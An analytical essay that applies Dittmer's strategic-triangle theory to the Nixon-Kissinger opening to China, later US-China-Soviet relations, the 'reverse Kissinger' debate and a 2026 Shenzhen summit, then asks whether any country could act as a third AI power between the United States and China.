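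Nixon had told Kissinger on 1 July not to show a willingness to abandon much of the support for Taiwan until necessary. Kissinger kept the defence treaty and diplomatic relations with Taipei out of the bargain, but he conceded a good deal for a first meeting. In return he got a summit and a promise that Zhou would talk to Hanoi about the war.

Zhou also said he feared that the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan might join to carve up China. Kissinger promised that his government would never collude against China. He offered to tell Beijing in advance about any major decisions with other great powers that might affect China, and to explain the American position in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow.

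Zhou preferred Nixon to visit Moscow first. He said China was afraid of nobody but was not looking for unnecessary trouble. Kissinger thought this might be the most significant sign of how worried the Chinese were about the Soviet Union. Zhou's preference also complicates Dittmer's picture of two wings jealously competing for the pivot. Zhou wanted America's friendship, but he seems to have been wary of provoking Moscow by appearing to get ahead of it.

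### The two summits of 1972

Nixon announced on 15 July 1971 that he would go to China, but his government still tried to keep a seat for Taipei at the United Nations. The National Security Archive recounts that the General Assembly admitted Beijing and expelled Taipei on 25 October, while Kissinger was on his way home from a second visit to China.

Nixon met Mao on 21 February 1972 and stayed in China for a week. Shortly before the trip, Kissinger had told him that the Chinese were as dangerous as the Russians, and more dangerous over a historical period. In Beijing, with Nixon's approval, Kissinger gave the Chinese detailed information about Soviet military deployments.

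The two governments ended the visit with the Shanghai Communiqué, in which each set out its position on the issues that divided them. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of one China, and did not challenge this view. It reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement and made the withdrawal of all its forces from Taiwan its ultimate objective. Both governments also said they opposed any country's attempt to dominate the Asia-Pacific region, an implicit reference to the Soviet Union.

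The Moscow summit nearly failed. On 8 May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used. Many of his advisers expected the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to cancel, but Brezhnev received Nixon two weeks later.

On 26 May they signed the two agreements known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites for missile defence, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement placed a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. China signed neither, but it benefited from the treaty because, without a large missile defence, the Soviet Union could not count on stopping even the small nuclear force China was building.

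### Kissinger's rule

Kissinger set out a rule for this diplomacy in his memoirs, *White House Years* (1979). As the Brazilian scholar Tancredi paraphrases it in *Estados Unidos, China e Rússia*, the United States should always have more options towards each potential opponent than those opponents had towards each other. In practice, this meant keeping closer relations with Moscow and Beijing than the two had with each other.

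The rule matches Dittmer's looser definition of the romantic triangle, so the other two need not be enemies. Suppose we rate each relationship from −10 to +10. If the United States is at +3 with one and +2 with the other, the rule holds as long as the relationship between those two is below +2. A pivot in that position is vulnerable, because a small improvement between the other two is enough to break the rule.

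Kissinger also warned, Tancredi reports, that the other two powers might retaliate if they came to believe the United States was manipulating them into staying enemies. His own government took that risk. By early 1971, according to the State Department's historians, it was trying to exaggerate the Soviet threat to China to encourage better relations with Washington.

Kissinger also did not treat the Soviets and the Chinese equally. He told Nixon in July 1971 that they would not collude with either power against the other, but throughout 1971 and 1972 he sent the Chinese accounts of his talks with the Soviets. In July 1972 he told a Chinese diplomat, Huang Hua, about a Soviet proposal for a nuclear non-aggression pact and said that no other government had heard of it from the Americans. There was a practical reason for giving the Chinese this information while the Soviets got treaties, since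 China was much weaker and had more to fear from a deal behind its back. Still, this means the lean towards Beijing that Kissinger had considered in 1969 was well under way by the time of the summits.

### Who gained and who paid

The Americans most wanted help leaving Vietnam, and they got little. Zhou said in July 1971 that he would talk to Hanoi, but in 1972 China carefully avoided any commitment to lobby it. When the United States asked China to intervene to prevent the possible execution of American prisoners, China replied that its position was "total non-interference". The State Department's historians conclude that Kissinger's effort to get China to influence North Vietnam "had little effect". Dittmer is more positive, saying that China cut its support for the war, which made the American withdrawal easier and later turned Hanoi against China. The documents from 1972 fit the historians'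 verdict better, at least for the period when Nixon most needed the help.

Other American gains are clearer. The United States no longer had to plan for China as an enemy in the same way, and it could reduce its forces in East Asia. It also gained a second relationship that it could improve whenever Moscow was difficult. Dittmer attributes American interest in China largely to a fear of losing the arms race, a fear he considers greatly exaggerated in retrospect.

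China gained security first. It had faced both superpowers as enemies, and now the United States was briefing it about the Soviet Union. The opening also helped China win wider diplomatic recognition, including from Japan, which switched ties from Taipei to Beijing within months of Nixon's visit. Access to Western markets came later and probably mattered more in the long run.

Moscow lost the advantage of an isolated China on its border, but SALT I gave it formal recognition as America's equal in strategic weapons. In 1971 Brezhnev had publicly made equal security for both sides his aim in the arms talks. Moscow also bought large amounts of American grain in 1972.

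Much of this harmed the government in Taipei, which had no part in the negotiations. Kissinger did not disclose the assurances he had given about its future. The harm was limited at first because Washington kept its embassy and the defence treaty, and in 1972 Taiwan acquired American submarines and won a programme to produce fighter aircraft jointly. But Washington was clearly moving away from Taipei. Tibetans who had resisted Chinese rule also lost American support, although the CIA was running down a guerrilla operation that had achieved little.

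### Did the opening produce détente?

Détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, reached its height at the Moscow summit, three months after Nixon went to Beijing. Many people have concluded that fear of the United States and China working together led the Soviets to agree to terms, a claim we can partly test by looking at the dates.

| Date | Washington and Beijing | Moscow and the West |
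|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Messages begin through Pakistan | SALT opens in Helsinki |
| August 1970 | Contact has lapsed after Cambodia | West Germany and the Soviet Union sign a treaty accepting Europe's borders |
| May 1971 | Nixon accepts Zhou's invitation | The superpowers announce a framework for SALT |
| July 1971 | Kissinger goes to Beijing; Nixon reveals the trip | The superpowers have already agreed on a summit in principle |
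| September 1971 | Kissinger prepares his second trip | The four occupying powers sign an agreement on Berlin |
| October 1971 | Beijing enters the United Nations | The superpowers announce the Moscow summit |
| February 1972 | Nixon visits China | SALT continues |
| May 1972 | Messages continue through Paris and New York | Nixon visits Moscow and signs SALT I |

Washington and Moscow outlined their arms agreement before the opening to China became public. On 20 May 1971 they announced that they would concentrate on limiting missile defences and would agree on some limits for offensive weapons at the same time, which is essentially what they signed a year later. Kissinger told Zhou in July that he and the Soviets had also already agreed in principle to hold a summit. The Soviets did not know then that he was in Beijing.

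Moscow had reasons for wanting détente that did not depend on China. By 1969 it had about as many missiles and bombers as the United States, so it could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. Tancredi, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, lists the Soviet aims as Nixon and Kissinger understood them: an arms agreement on favourable terms, Western food and technology, recognition of Eastern Europe's borders, and freedom to pursue Soviet interests in the Third World without risking a new war.

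West Germany had tied ratification of its 1970 treaty with Moscow to a satisfactory settlement on Berlin, and Moscow badly wanted the treaty. This gave Nixon some influence, because the United States was one of the four powers that had to agree to a settlement. Kissinger's strategy of "linkage" was to make progress on what the Soviets wanted depend on their behaviour elsewhere, and it could work over Berlin without any help from China.

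The case that the opening to China made Moscow more cooperative with Washington rests mostly on timing. The two governments had set no date for a Moscow summit before 15 July 1971, and they announced one on 12 October. The documents in the State Department's *Between Beijing and Moscow* cover exactly these twelve weeks. Kissinger claimed in his memoirs that the news from Beijing made Soviet diplomats much more forthcoming, which seems likely. But the Berlin agreement, reached in the same period, removed the main obstacle the Soviets had raised to a summit.

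Brezhnev's decision to receive Nixon in May 1972 is hard to interpret for the same reason. If he had cancelled over the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, he would have left the Americans on good terms with Beijing but not with Moscow. He might also have wrecked the treaty with West Germany, whose parliament voted on it five days before Nixon arrived. Either risk could have been enough to persuade him to go ahead with the summit.

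China's quarrel with the Soviet Union may have contributed more to détente than its reconciliation with the United States did. By 1969 the Soviet Union had around thirty divisions facing China, and it would have wanted less tension with the West even without the American opening to China. So Soviet fear of China could have contributed to détente even if Kissinger's diplomacy didn't cause that fear.

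The opening probably brought the summit forward and made Brezhnev less willing to cancel it. It is much harder to argue that there would have been no arms agreement without the opening. Beforehand, Kissinger warned Nixon that the opening might "panic the Soviet Union into sharp hostility", though he hoped it would have a good effect on Moscow in the longer term if they managed it carefully.

### Measuring how the three responded to each other

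In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the American political scientists Goldstein and Freeman looked for these influences statistically in about forty years of relations among the three powers. They used event data, for which coders read news reports and score each government's actions towards another from cooperative to hostile. Three countries produce six series of scores, because each acts towards two others. One series might show, for example, how friendly China was towards the Soviet Union over time.

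Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the recent past of all six:

behaviour now = constant + effects of past behaviour in all six series + error

If past American behaviour towards the Soviet Union predicts later American behaviour towards it, the Americans are mostly following routine. If past Soviet behaviour towards the United States improves the prediction, they are reciprocating. There is a triangular effect if adding China's past behaviour towards either country, or either country's past behaviour towards China, also improves the prediction.

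Goldstein and Freeman found that all three countries behaved with a fairly stable mixture of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. The three relationships were also connected in complex and unequal ways, which fits Dittmer's conditions for a strategic triangle. The reciprocity supports their book's broader argument that a state can get a rival to cooperate by making a friendly move and then responding in kind.

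The results are less useful for judging the opening itself. A stable pattern suggests that the three governments responded to one another in much the same way before and after 1972, even though some of their relations became much friendlier. But coders who rely on news reports cannot score secret messages, so they would have missed the exchange through Pakistan and dated the opening from the table-tennis team's visit. The method also detects which actions came first, so a government that acts in anticipation of another's move can appear to have caused that move.

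### From pivot to partner

After 1972 the United States gradually gave up the middle position. When Kissinger met Mao and Zhou in February 1973, they talked at length about the Soviet Union. Keatley writes in *War politics and 10 million girls* that this common concern made both sides willing to overlook their other differences. That year the United States and China opened liaison offices in each other's capitals, and these offices performed most of the functions of an embassy.

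Progress then stalled until the end of the decade, largely over Taiwan. On 1 January 1979 President Jimmy Carter recognised the People's Republic and broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei. He also withdrew the remaining American troops from the island and gave the year's notice needed to end the defence treaty. Zhou, who had died in 1976, had asked for nearly all of this in 1971. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which provided for continued arms sales, so the United States never met all of China's demands.

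Cooperation now extended to intelligence. When the Iranian revolution deprived the United States of the stations it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests, China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, suggested that the Americans set up replacements in China. Dittmer also notes that a Chinese military official told visiting senators that Beijing would welcome a larger American navy in the Pacific, although China had treated that navy as a threat ten years earlier.

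The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 pushed Washington further towards Beijing. Carter asked the Senate to put aside SALT II, the arms treaty he and Brezhnev had signed that June, although both sides observed its limits until 1986. The United States and China were now close to a stable marriage, with the Soviet Union as the outcast. Washington thereby gave up most of its influence in Moscow, because it had little left to offer the Soviets that they could fear losing to China.

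China loosened the arrangement first. Its leaders resented President Ronald Reagan's arms sales to Taiwan and had begun to think that the Soviet Union, now fighting in Afghanistan, was less dangerous. In March 1982 Brezhnev offered to improve relations. In August the United States promised Beijing that it would gradually reduce the arms sales. The next month the Chinese party leader, Hu Yaobang, declared that China would never attach itself to any great power, and in October China began regular talks with Moscow. By repairing its Soviet tie while keeping its American one, China was moving from spouse to pivot in the triangle.

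The talks went slowly because China insisted that Moscow first remove three obstacles: its troops along the border and in Mongolia, its occupation of Afghanistan, and its support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. Brezhnev and the two leaders who followed him made no serious concessions. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce the cost of Soviet commitments abroad and gave way on all three. He announced a partial withdrawal from Mongolia, took the last Soviet troops out of Afghanistan in February 1989 and pressed Vietnam to leave Cambodia. That May he went to Beijing, and the two governments normalised relations after three decades of hostility.

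Dittmer gives the United States much of the credit for the Sino-Soviet rapprochement. He argues that American protection made China confident enough to negotiate with the Soviet Union, which it could not have deterred alone. This may explain why China was willing to talk in 1982, but the breakthrough came only once a Soviet leader was willing to meet China's conditions. If Dittmer is right, a pivot that makes a frightened wing feel safe also makes it easier for that wing to settle with its enemy. The United States had protected China for its own reasons, and by 1989 China no longer needed the protection.

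## What a pivot needs, tested on Russia and China today

A country can be friendly with two enemies and get very little for it. Dittmer's work and the history of the opening to China suggest five conditions that it has to meet before it can profit as a pivot:

- The other two are more hostile to each other than either is to the pivot. Otherwise they can settle matters directly and have little reason to pay for a third country's friendship.
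- Each wants something the pivot can give, though not necessarily the same thing. In 1972 China wanted protection, while Moscow wanted an arms treaty and grain.
- The pivot can credibly move towards either. A wing won't pay for a friendship it cannot lose, or bid for one it cannot win.
- The pivot has enough weight for its choice to matter to both.
- Neither wing can punish the pivot for dealing with the other by more than the dealing is worth.

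The United States was powerful enough to be a pivot between Japan and China as well, but Dittmer thinks it did that job badly because it had a strong alliance with Tokyo, China seemed to be the one challenging the territorial status quo, and Americans felt threatened by China's rise. In 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat and Japanese patrol boats collided near the disputed Senkaku islands, the United States explicitly promised to defend Japan's claim, so Beijing could hardly hope to win Washington over. In the triangle with Moscow and Beijing, by contrast, the United States was the least threatened of the three and could be more detached, which suggests that a pivot probably needs to fear the wings less than they fear each other.

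### Mediators, balancers, brokers and swing states

A mediator tries to help two enemies settle their quarrel. Dittmer blurs the difference between a mediator and a pivot, because he expects the pivot to mediate between the wings and says it provides a public good when it reconciles them. But by his own ranking, a pivot is worse off once the wings make peace. A self-interested pivot would therefore calm the quarrel enough to prevent a war but stop well short of ending it.

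In classic balance-of-power theory, a balancer supports the weaker side against the stronger and switches sides if their relative strength changes. It needs good relations with only one side at a time. Dittmer points out that Nixon did more by courting both communist powers at once. When the United States leaned heavily towards China after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it acted more like a balancer.

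A broker puts two parties in touch or carries a deal between them, as Pakistan did for Washington and Beijing. It needs the trust of both but not much power, and the two parties no longer need it once they talk directly. Washington and Beijing also wanted to become friends, whereas a pivot benefits when the other two powers don't.

A swing state has not committed to either of two rivals, and both court it. The term now covers many of the countries choosing between American and Chinese AI. A swing state's bargaining power comes mostly from a decision it has yet to make, whereas a pivot has already built good relations with both sides and can keep using them. A triangle can have only one pivot, but there can be a dozen swing states at once, each too small to affect the balance alone.

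### Is the strongest power the natural pivot?

Dittmer argues that the strongest of the three powers is best qualified to be the pivot, provided it can mediate. Its friendship is worth the most, so both of the others should want it, and neither will want to pay for arming against it. If one power grows faster, he expects the others to move towards it. When a weaker power catches up with a stronger one, classical realists would expect a fairly stable balance, while power transition theorists would expect a greater danger of war.

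Caplow's theory of coalitions suggests the opposite, since the two weaker powers may combine against the strongest. Dittmer allows for this, but only when they cannot come to terms with the strongest. Such combinations have been rather common. The United States has been stronger than China and Russia by most measures since 1945, but it was the pivot between them for only about a decade.

China came close to being the pivot in the 1980s, when it was the weakest of the three. The Asan Forum's *Country Report* (2025) cites the Chinese scholar Xu Chaojin, who argues that China made up for its lack of power by exploiting the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each superpower feared the other far more than it feared China, and the two were evenly enough matched that China's choice between them mattered.

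That position lasted only as long as the Cold War did. A weak pivot depends on bad relations between the wings, while a strong one can offer them protection and markets even when their relations improve. Strength therefore helps, but the Chinese case shows that it isn't necessary, and the American record since the 1980s suggests that it is far from sufficient. A very strong power can also frighten the other two into aligning with each other.

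### The "reverse Kissinger"

In February 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the United States had to keep Russia from becoming China's "permanent junior partner". He said that isolating Moscow completely would make it wholly dependent on Beijing and could leave the United States facing two nuclear powers aligned against it. People call this idea the "reverse Kissinger" because Nixon and Kissinger courted China, which was then weaker than the Soviet Union, and Washington would now court Russia.

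The American Russia specialist Thomas Graham had made a fuller case in 2023, which Sanshiro Hosaka describes in a paper for the Estonian think tank ICDS. Graham thought the United States still needed a strong Russia to maintain regional balances of power in Asia, and should therefore offer Moscow trade, technology and diplomatic alternatives so that Russia could avoid becoming China's junior partner.

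Rubio's own aim was modest. Lyle Goldstein (2025), in *Reverse Kissinger?*, quotes him as unsure that the United States could ever completely separate Russia from China. But unless those two fall out, the United States cannot be the pivot, however well it gets on with either of them. The table shows the four possible combinations of the other two ties if China and Russia remain friendly, with scores at *w* = 1.5.

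| US–China tie | US–Russia tie | Pattern | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable marriage | −3.5 (outcast) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Negative | Positive | Romantic triangle | −1.5 (wing) | −1.5 | 3.5 (pivot) |
| Positive | Negative | Romantic triangle | −1.5 (wing) | 3.5 (pivot) | −1.5 |
| Positive | Positive | Ménage à trois | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the United States befriended Russia and remained hostile to China, Russia would be the pivot. Washington and Moscow would each gain 2 points, but Moscow could then seek concessions from both sides in return for its support. Li Ze, another scholar in the Asan Forum's survey, reaches the same conclusion without using a points system. He advises China to prevent this outcome by supporting Russia's strategic interests and respecting its standing as a great power.

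To become the pivot, the United States would need good relations with both Russia and China, and a serious quarrel between them. That quarrel already existed when Nixon took office. Hosaka shows that there is plenty of friction between the two today. China is expanding into Central Asia and the South Caucasus, Russia has revived its alliance with North Korea, and they spy on each other. But the two governments manage these tensions, and they settled and demilitarised their border in the 1990s, so a conflict like the fighting of 1969 seems unlikely soon.

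Wishnick (2015), in *The New China-Russia-U.S. Triangle*, argued that such differences would not undermine the partnership because they mostly concern particular regions, while the partnership rests on a shared view of domestic and world politics that both governments consider vital to their regimes' survival. This argument has held up well, as the partnership has lasted through more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine, from which China has kept some distance.

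Trade also ties Russia to China. According to Liu Fenghua, whose work the Asan Forum also covers, trade between them rose by 29 per cent in 2022 and 26 per cent in 2023, to $240 billion, and the yuan became Russia's main reserve currency. China matters far more to Russia's trade than Russia does to China's. Rubio could cite this imbalance as a reason for Moscow to want other partners, and some Russian experts worry about it. But it also means that China could do Russia enormous harm if Moscow changed sides. Liu expects the two to keep drawing closer for another six to ten years, even though Russia won't be content with the result.

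Because of the war in Ukraine, the United States would have to concede a great deal to win Russia's friendship. Washington could offer to lift sanctions and support a settlement that suits Moscow, but much of the harm would fall on Ukraine and America's European allies. Hosaka expects Russia to accept such concessions and still treat the United States as its main adversary. Oleksandr Danylyuk, in RUSI's *Criticism of the 'Reverse Kissinger'* (2025), adds that if Russia goes unpunished for the invasion, China risks less by working with Russia.

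Japan has tried a version of this policy. From 2016 to 2019 its prime minister, Shinzo Abe, offered Russia economic cooperation, hoping to settle a territorial dispute and keep Russia from moving closer to China, but he achieved neither. Abe recalled that Putin criticised the United States openly but was notably careful about China. The United States can offer much more than Japan could, including relief from its own sanctions, so Abe's failure doesn't prove that an American attempt would fail. But Putin also told Abe that he had no illusions about the United States, and he may doubt that one president's promises will bind the next.

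The results so far support the critics. Danylyuk writes that China and Russia held a record number of top-level meetings in 2025 and that Xi Jinping signed more than twenty documents with Putin's government in Moscow that May. He thinks American policy contributed to this by seeking compromises with Russia while increasing pressure on China. That is plausible, although trade between the two countries had been growing quickly since 2022 and the relationship might have deepened anyway. Avioutskii (2026), in *Sommet de Shenzhen, la stratégie Trump mise à nu et l'essor sino-russe*, also concludes that the attempt to detach Russia from China has failed.

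Some critics would approach both powers, or China alone. Goldstein prefers a "double Kissinger", improving relations with both Moscow and Beijing. In the table, this raises the US score from −3.5 to 0.5, the best available, and it does not require splitting Russia from China first. Danylyuk wants an understanding with China. Washington and Beijing would agree to avoid war and jointly control the spread of sensitive technologies, and China would renounce force against Taiwan. Beijing might then help put pressure on Russia. This seems more achievable than winning over Moscow, but it would make China the pivot.

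Hosaka would do nearly the opposite of what Rubio suggested and keep up the sanctions and the military aid to Ukraine. He expects the strain to worsen the contradictions between Russia and China. It might, but a Russia under heavier sanctions would also need China more, which was Rubio's concern.

### Who is the pivot now?

Wishnick thought as early as 2015 that China seemed to have taken over the pivot's role. That September, Xi received Putin in Beijing and then met Obama in Washington, when American relations with Russia were the worst since the Cold War. In 2026, Trump and then Putin travelled to China (Shi 2026, *First Trump, then Putin go to China*).

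But an analyst quoted by Shi says China treats the two relationships as "parallel tracks" and has no need to balance them against each other. Wishnick also described the new triangle as parallel interactions in separate spheres, and she doubted that anyone could still use one relationship as leverage on another. If they are right, China has two valuable relationships, but neither depends on the other, so there is no strategic triangle in Dittmer's sense and China is not a pivot.

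China meets most of the conditions. The United States and Russia have worse relations with each other than either has with China, at least judging by sanctions rather than friendly statements. Trump wants China to buy more from American farmers and has said he needs its help to end the war in Ukraine. Russia needs China as a market and a supplier. China is also clearly powerful enough to act as the pivot.

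China is less free to move, though. Li describes the current pattern as a marriage between China and Russia, and thinks a romantic triangle with China as the pivot would suit Beijing best among the patterns that might replace it. But he warns his government against pursuing this, because if China took up an American offer and Russia resented it, China could end up facing American containment alone. Washington can also punish China for helping Russia. Danylyuk attributes China's caution after the invasion of Ukraine mainly to its fear of secondary sanctions, which penalize those who do business with a sanctioned country.

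Russia is a weaker candidate for pivot. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and it cannot easily threaten to leave China, its main customer. A generous American offer might change the signs in Russia's favour, as in the second row of the table, but Russia would still lack much of the freedom that a pivot needs.

Brookings' *America's lost advantage in the strategic triangle* argues that the closeness of China and Russia limits the United States' ability to exploit their differences. Feng Shaolei, a Chinese scholar of Russia, goes further in a 2021 essay that reappeared in 文化纵横's *中俄美元首会晤的真正看点，在于三方关系的重新定位* (2026). He argues that Washington cannot turn the old "Kissinger triangle" against the two countries today. He writes that Putin formed his view of China through long experience, and that the partnership grew out of crises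 the two countries went through together.

### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of their countries. They sat at a round table for 90 minutes, according to The Star's *Once unthinkable, Trump-Xi-Putin summit makes Russia and Beijing the biggest winners* (2026), and issued a short joint declaration. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points:

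- The three countries, as permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, commit themselves to reforming the UN.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
- They stress the principle of state consent and the immunity of state officials, and agree that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
- They reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one. They will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

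The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention Ukraine, Iran, Taiwan or artificial intelligence. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, but that understanding was between only two of the three leaders.

The nuclear promise is a small one. Trump has wanted a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear weapons since his first term, but China has always refused on the ground that it has far fewer of them than the other two. The Shenzhen declaration doesn't mention such a treaty. Its line about nuclear war is one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, observes that even the statement those two issued in 1987 named Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were then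 fighting. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

The Shenzhen trilateral looked at first sight like a ménage à trois. Hindustan Times' *What the Shenzhen trilateral signalled, and what it didn’t* (2026) says it had the symbolism of a "G3-style arrangement", but that the leaders' larger ambitions still diverge. Nikolai Vavilov, a commentator on Russian state media, instead described three equidistant centres, like the Three Kingdoms of ancient China, and credited Russia with bringing them together (reported in Попов (2026), *"Троецарство" XXI века без Европы*).

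A better test of a friendly tie is whether either side gives anything up for it, and the declaration required very little of anyone. Its points on the UN and the International Criminal Court are mostly about what the three want from the rest of the world. The court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023, and Trump's government had imposed sanctions on the court, so both leaders were glad to criticise it.

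The three relationships behind the declaration also differ widely. China and Russia remain close partners. The United States and China were getting on better than they had for some time. Pang (2026), in *El factor Rusia en la “estabilidad estratégica constructiva” entre China y EEUU*, recalls that Xi urged Trump in October 2025 to avoid a vicious circle of retaliation. In Shenzhen, the two held their third substantial meeting of 2026. Trump and Putin, by contrast, had not held talks since their 2025 meeting in Alaska, which failed to produce a deal on Ukraine (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026). Trump has rejected new sanctions on Russia, but existing ones still bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West.

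The tie between Washington and Moscow therefore looks like the weakest of the three. Dittmer's looser definition requires only that the wings get on better with the pivot than with each other, which makes this a romantic triangle with China as the pivot. Under the stricter definition, the answer depends on whether America's ties with China and Russia count as friendly or hostile. Reasonable people could defend any row of the table, but the United States is not the pivot in any of them.

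Most commentators named Putin or Xi as the winner, and The Star named both. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI told reporters that Putin had escaped "pariah status", while Trump had gained only a photo opportunity he didn't need. However, if the summit really had turned a marriage into a ménage, the United States would have gained 4 points, and China and Russia would have lost 1 each.

Perhaps China and Russia benefit less from each other's quarrels with Washington than *w* = 1.5 implies. If *w* is below 1, a spouse gains from a ménage, which would have given Xi good reason to host the meeting. Or he and Putin may have expected the meeting to leave the three relationships much as they were, in which case they lost nothing by it and Putin gained some respectability. The thin declaration makes the second explanation more likely.

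The promised dialogue would be a better guide than the summit to whether the relationships are changing. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials of the three countries would continue to coordinate, which would begin to provide the working framework that Feng thought the triangle lacked. If China accepted limits on its arsenal in return for something from Washington, Moscow would have to consider the effect on its own security, and each relationship would clearly depend on the others.

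American politics may prevent the talks from getting that far. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the summit made American allies nervous. The leader of the Senate Democrats called it a betrayal. Even Vavilov, who was delighted with the new format, said the next meeting might have to wait until 2032, when he expects the Republicans to return to power. If Moscow and Beijing see American friendship as one party's policy, neither has much reason to abandon the other for it.

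## Whether there is a third AI power

A third AI power would be a state or coalition whose choices could change the balance in AI between the United States and China. This is Dittmer's requirement that each player be essential, and few countries come close to meeting it. Even if a country with a national AI strategy, good universities and a well-known start-up changed sides, the contest between the two leaders might go much the same way.

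A country could become essential by rivalling the leaders, with enough computing power and good enough models to be a valuable partner for either. It could also become essential by controlling something the leaders need for their own models and cannot get elsewhere, even if it had no notable models of its own.

### How far behind the rest are

Computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI power to count. Developers train and run large models in data centres full of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. The research group Epoch AI's tracker, *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and production data to estimate where those chips have gone. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, counts the notable models each country produces. The Next Web (2026) reports the index's figures for private investment.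 Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the expected capital spending of the American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as a model count for South Korea.

| Measure | United States | China | Others | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Chips since 2022, estimated October 2026 |
| Notable models | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | 2025 |
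| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | 2025 |
| Capital spending, much of it on AI | over $700 billion (five companies) | – | – | Expected for 2026 |

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Brookings notes that the investment figure excludes much of the money the state directs into AI, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An older Epoch AI figure, which gave China 15 per cent in May 2025, was based on known clusters of chips rather than trade, so the lower number in the table doesn't necessarily mean that China's share has fallen.

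Caplow's test is whether the third power is stronger than the gap between the two rivals. In computing power that gap is 62 points, and all other countries together have about 18. If they all let China use their chips, the combined total would be 28, against 72 for the United States. Even if China had twice as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates, the gap would be 52. Other governments also couldn't hand over all 18 points, because American cloud companies own some of the data centres in their countries.

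The next few years probably won't change this. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have around 15 per cent of the world's computing power, Europe 5 per cent, and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent. The United States would then have about 69 per cent, 54 points more than China. Europe and the other countries would have 16 per cent between them, so adding all of their computing power to China's would not close the gap.

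The contest looks much closer if one compares the models themselves. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by less than three percentage points, although American private investment was 23 times as large. Even with a gap that small, a modest third contribution would probably not be decisive, because countries can't pool the quality of their models as they can pool chips. Two data centres can share a large job, but combining a good French model with a better Chinese one does not produce something better than both. A newcomer would need a model near the front, and almost nobody else is trying to build one on that scale. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in a chart by Poleg, last updated in August 2026.

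Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world bipolar. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow. If there is a third AI power today, it must be a supplier.

### What the leaders cannot make alone

Suppliers of new chips have a lot of influence because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast. Stanford HAI puts the growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, so chips more than a year old make up only about 30 per cent of the total. If the United States could get no more chips while China kept growing at the world's rate, China would go from 10 to 72, level with the United States, in about twenty months. In practice China could not grow that fast, since it needs many of the same suppliers. But a country with almost no computing power of its own could change the balance far more by withholding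 a vital part than by lending its data centres to one side.

Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light, is the best-known chokepoint. Only the Dutch company ASML can make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and Bond University explains that nobody can make the most advanced chips without them. EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025) says the world relies on ASML's machines, including older types, to make roughly 90 per cent of all semiconductors.

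China has no EUV machines for commercial production. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) report that it is likely five to ten years away from producing its own, or from replacing the American software used to design leading chips. It has many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, but it needs ASML to service them. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) describe these machines as China's way to self-sufficiency. They want the allies to deny all lithography exports to China by default and to restrict servicing.

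The Netherlands could shift the balance in either direction. It could let ASML sell EUV machines to China, which might save China years, or it could stop ASML from servicing the machines China already has, which would make Chinese production harder. It has already made the most important choice by withholding EUV machines, and the United States pressed it hard to impose controls.

Fabrication depends on a single company as well. Stanford HAI says that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, though its American expansion began operating in 2025. Taiwan would be the strongest candidate for third power if importance to AI were enough, but it has almost no freedom to change sides because China claims the island and the United States arms it. Its role in AI gives both great powers more reason to care about what happens there, but doesn't let its government offer chips to whichever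 of them gives it better terms.

The third scarce part is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data quickly to an AI processor. South Korean companies lead in making it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that share could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

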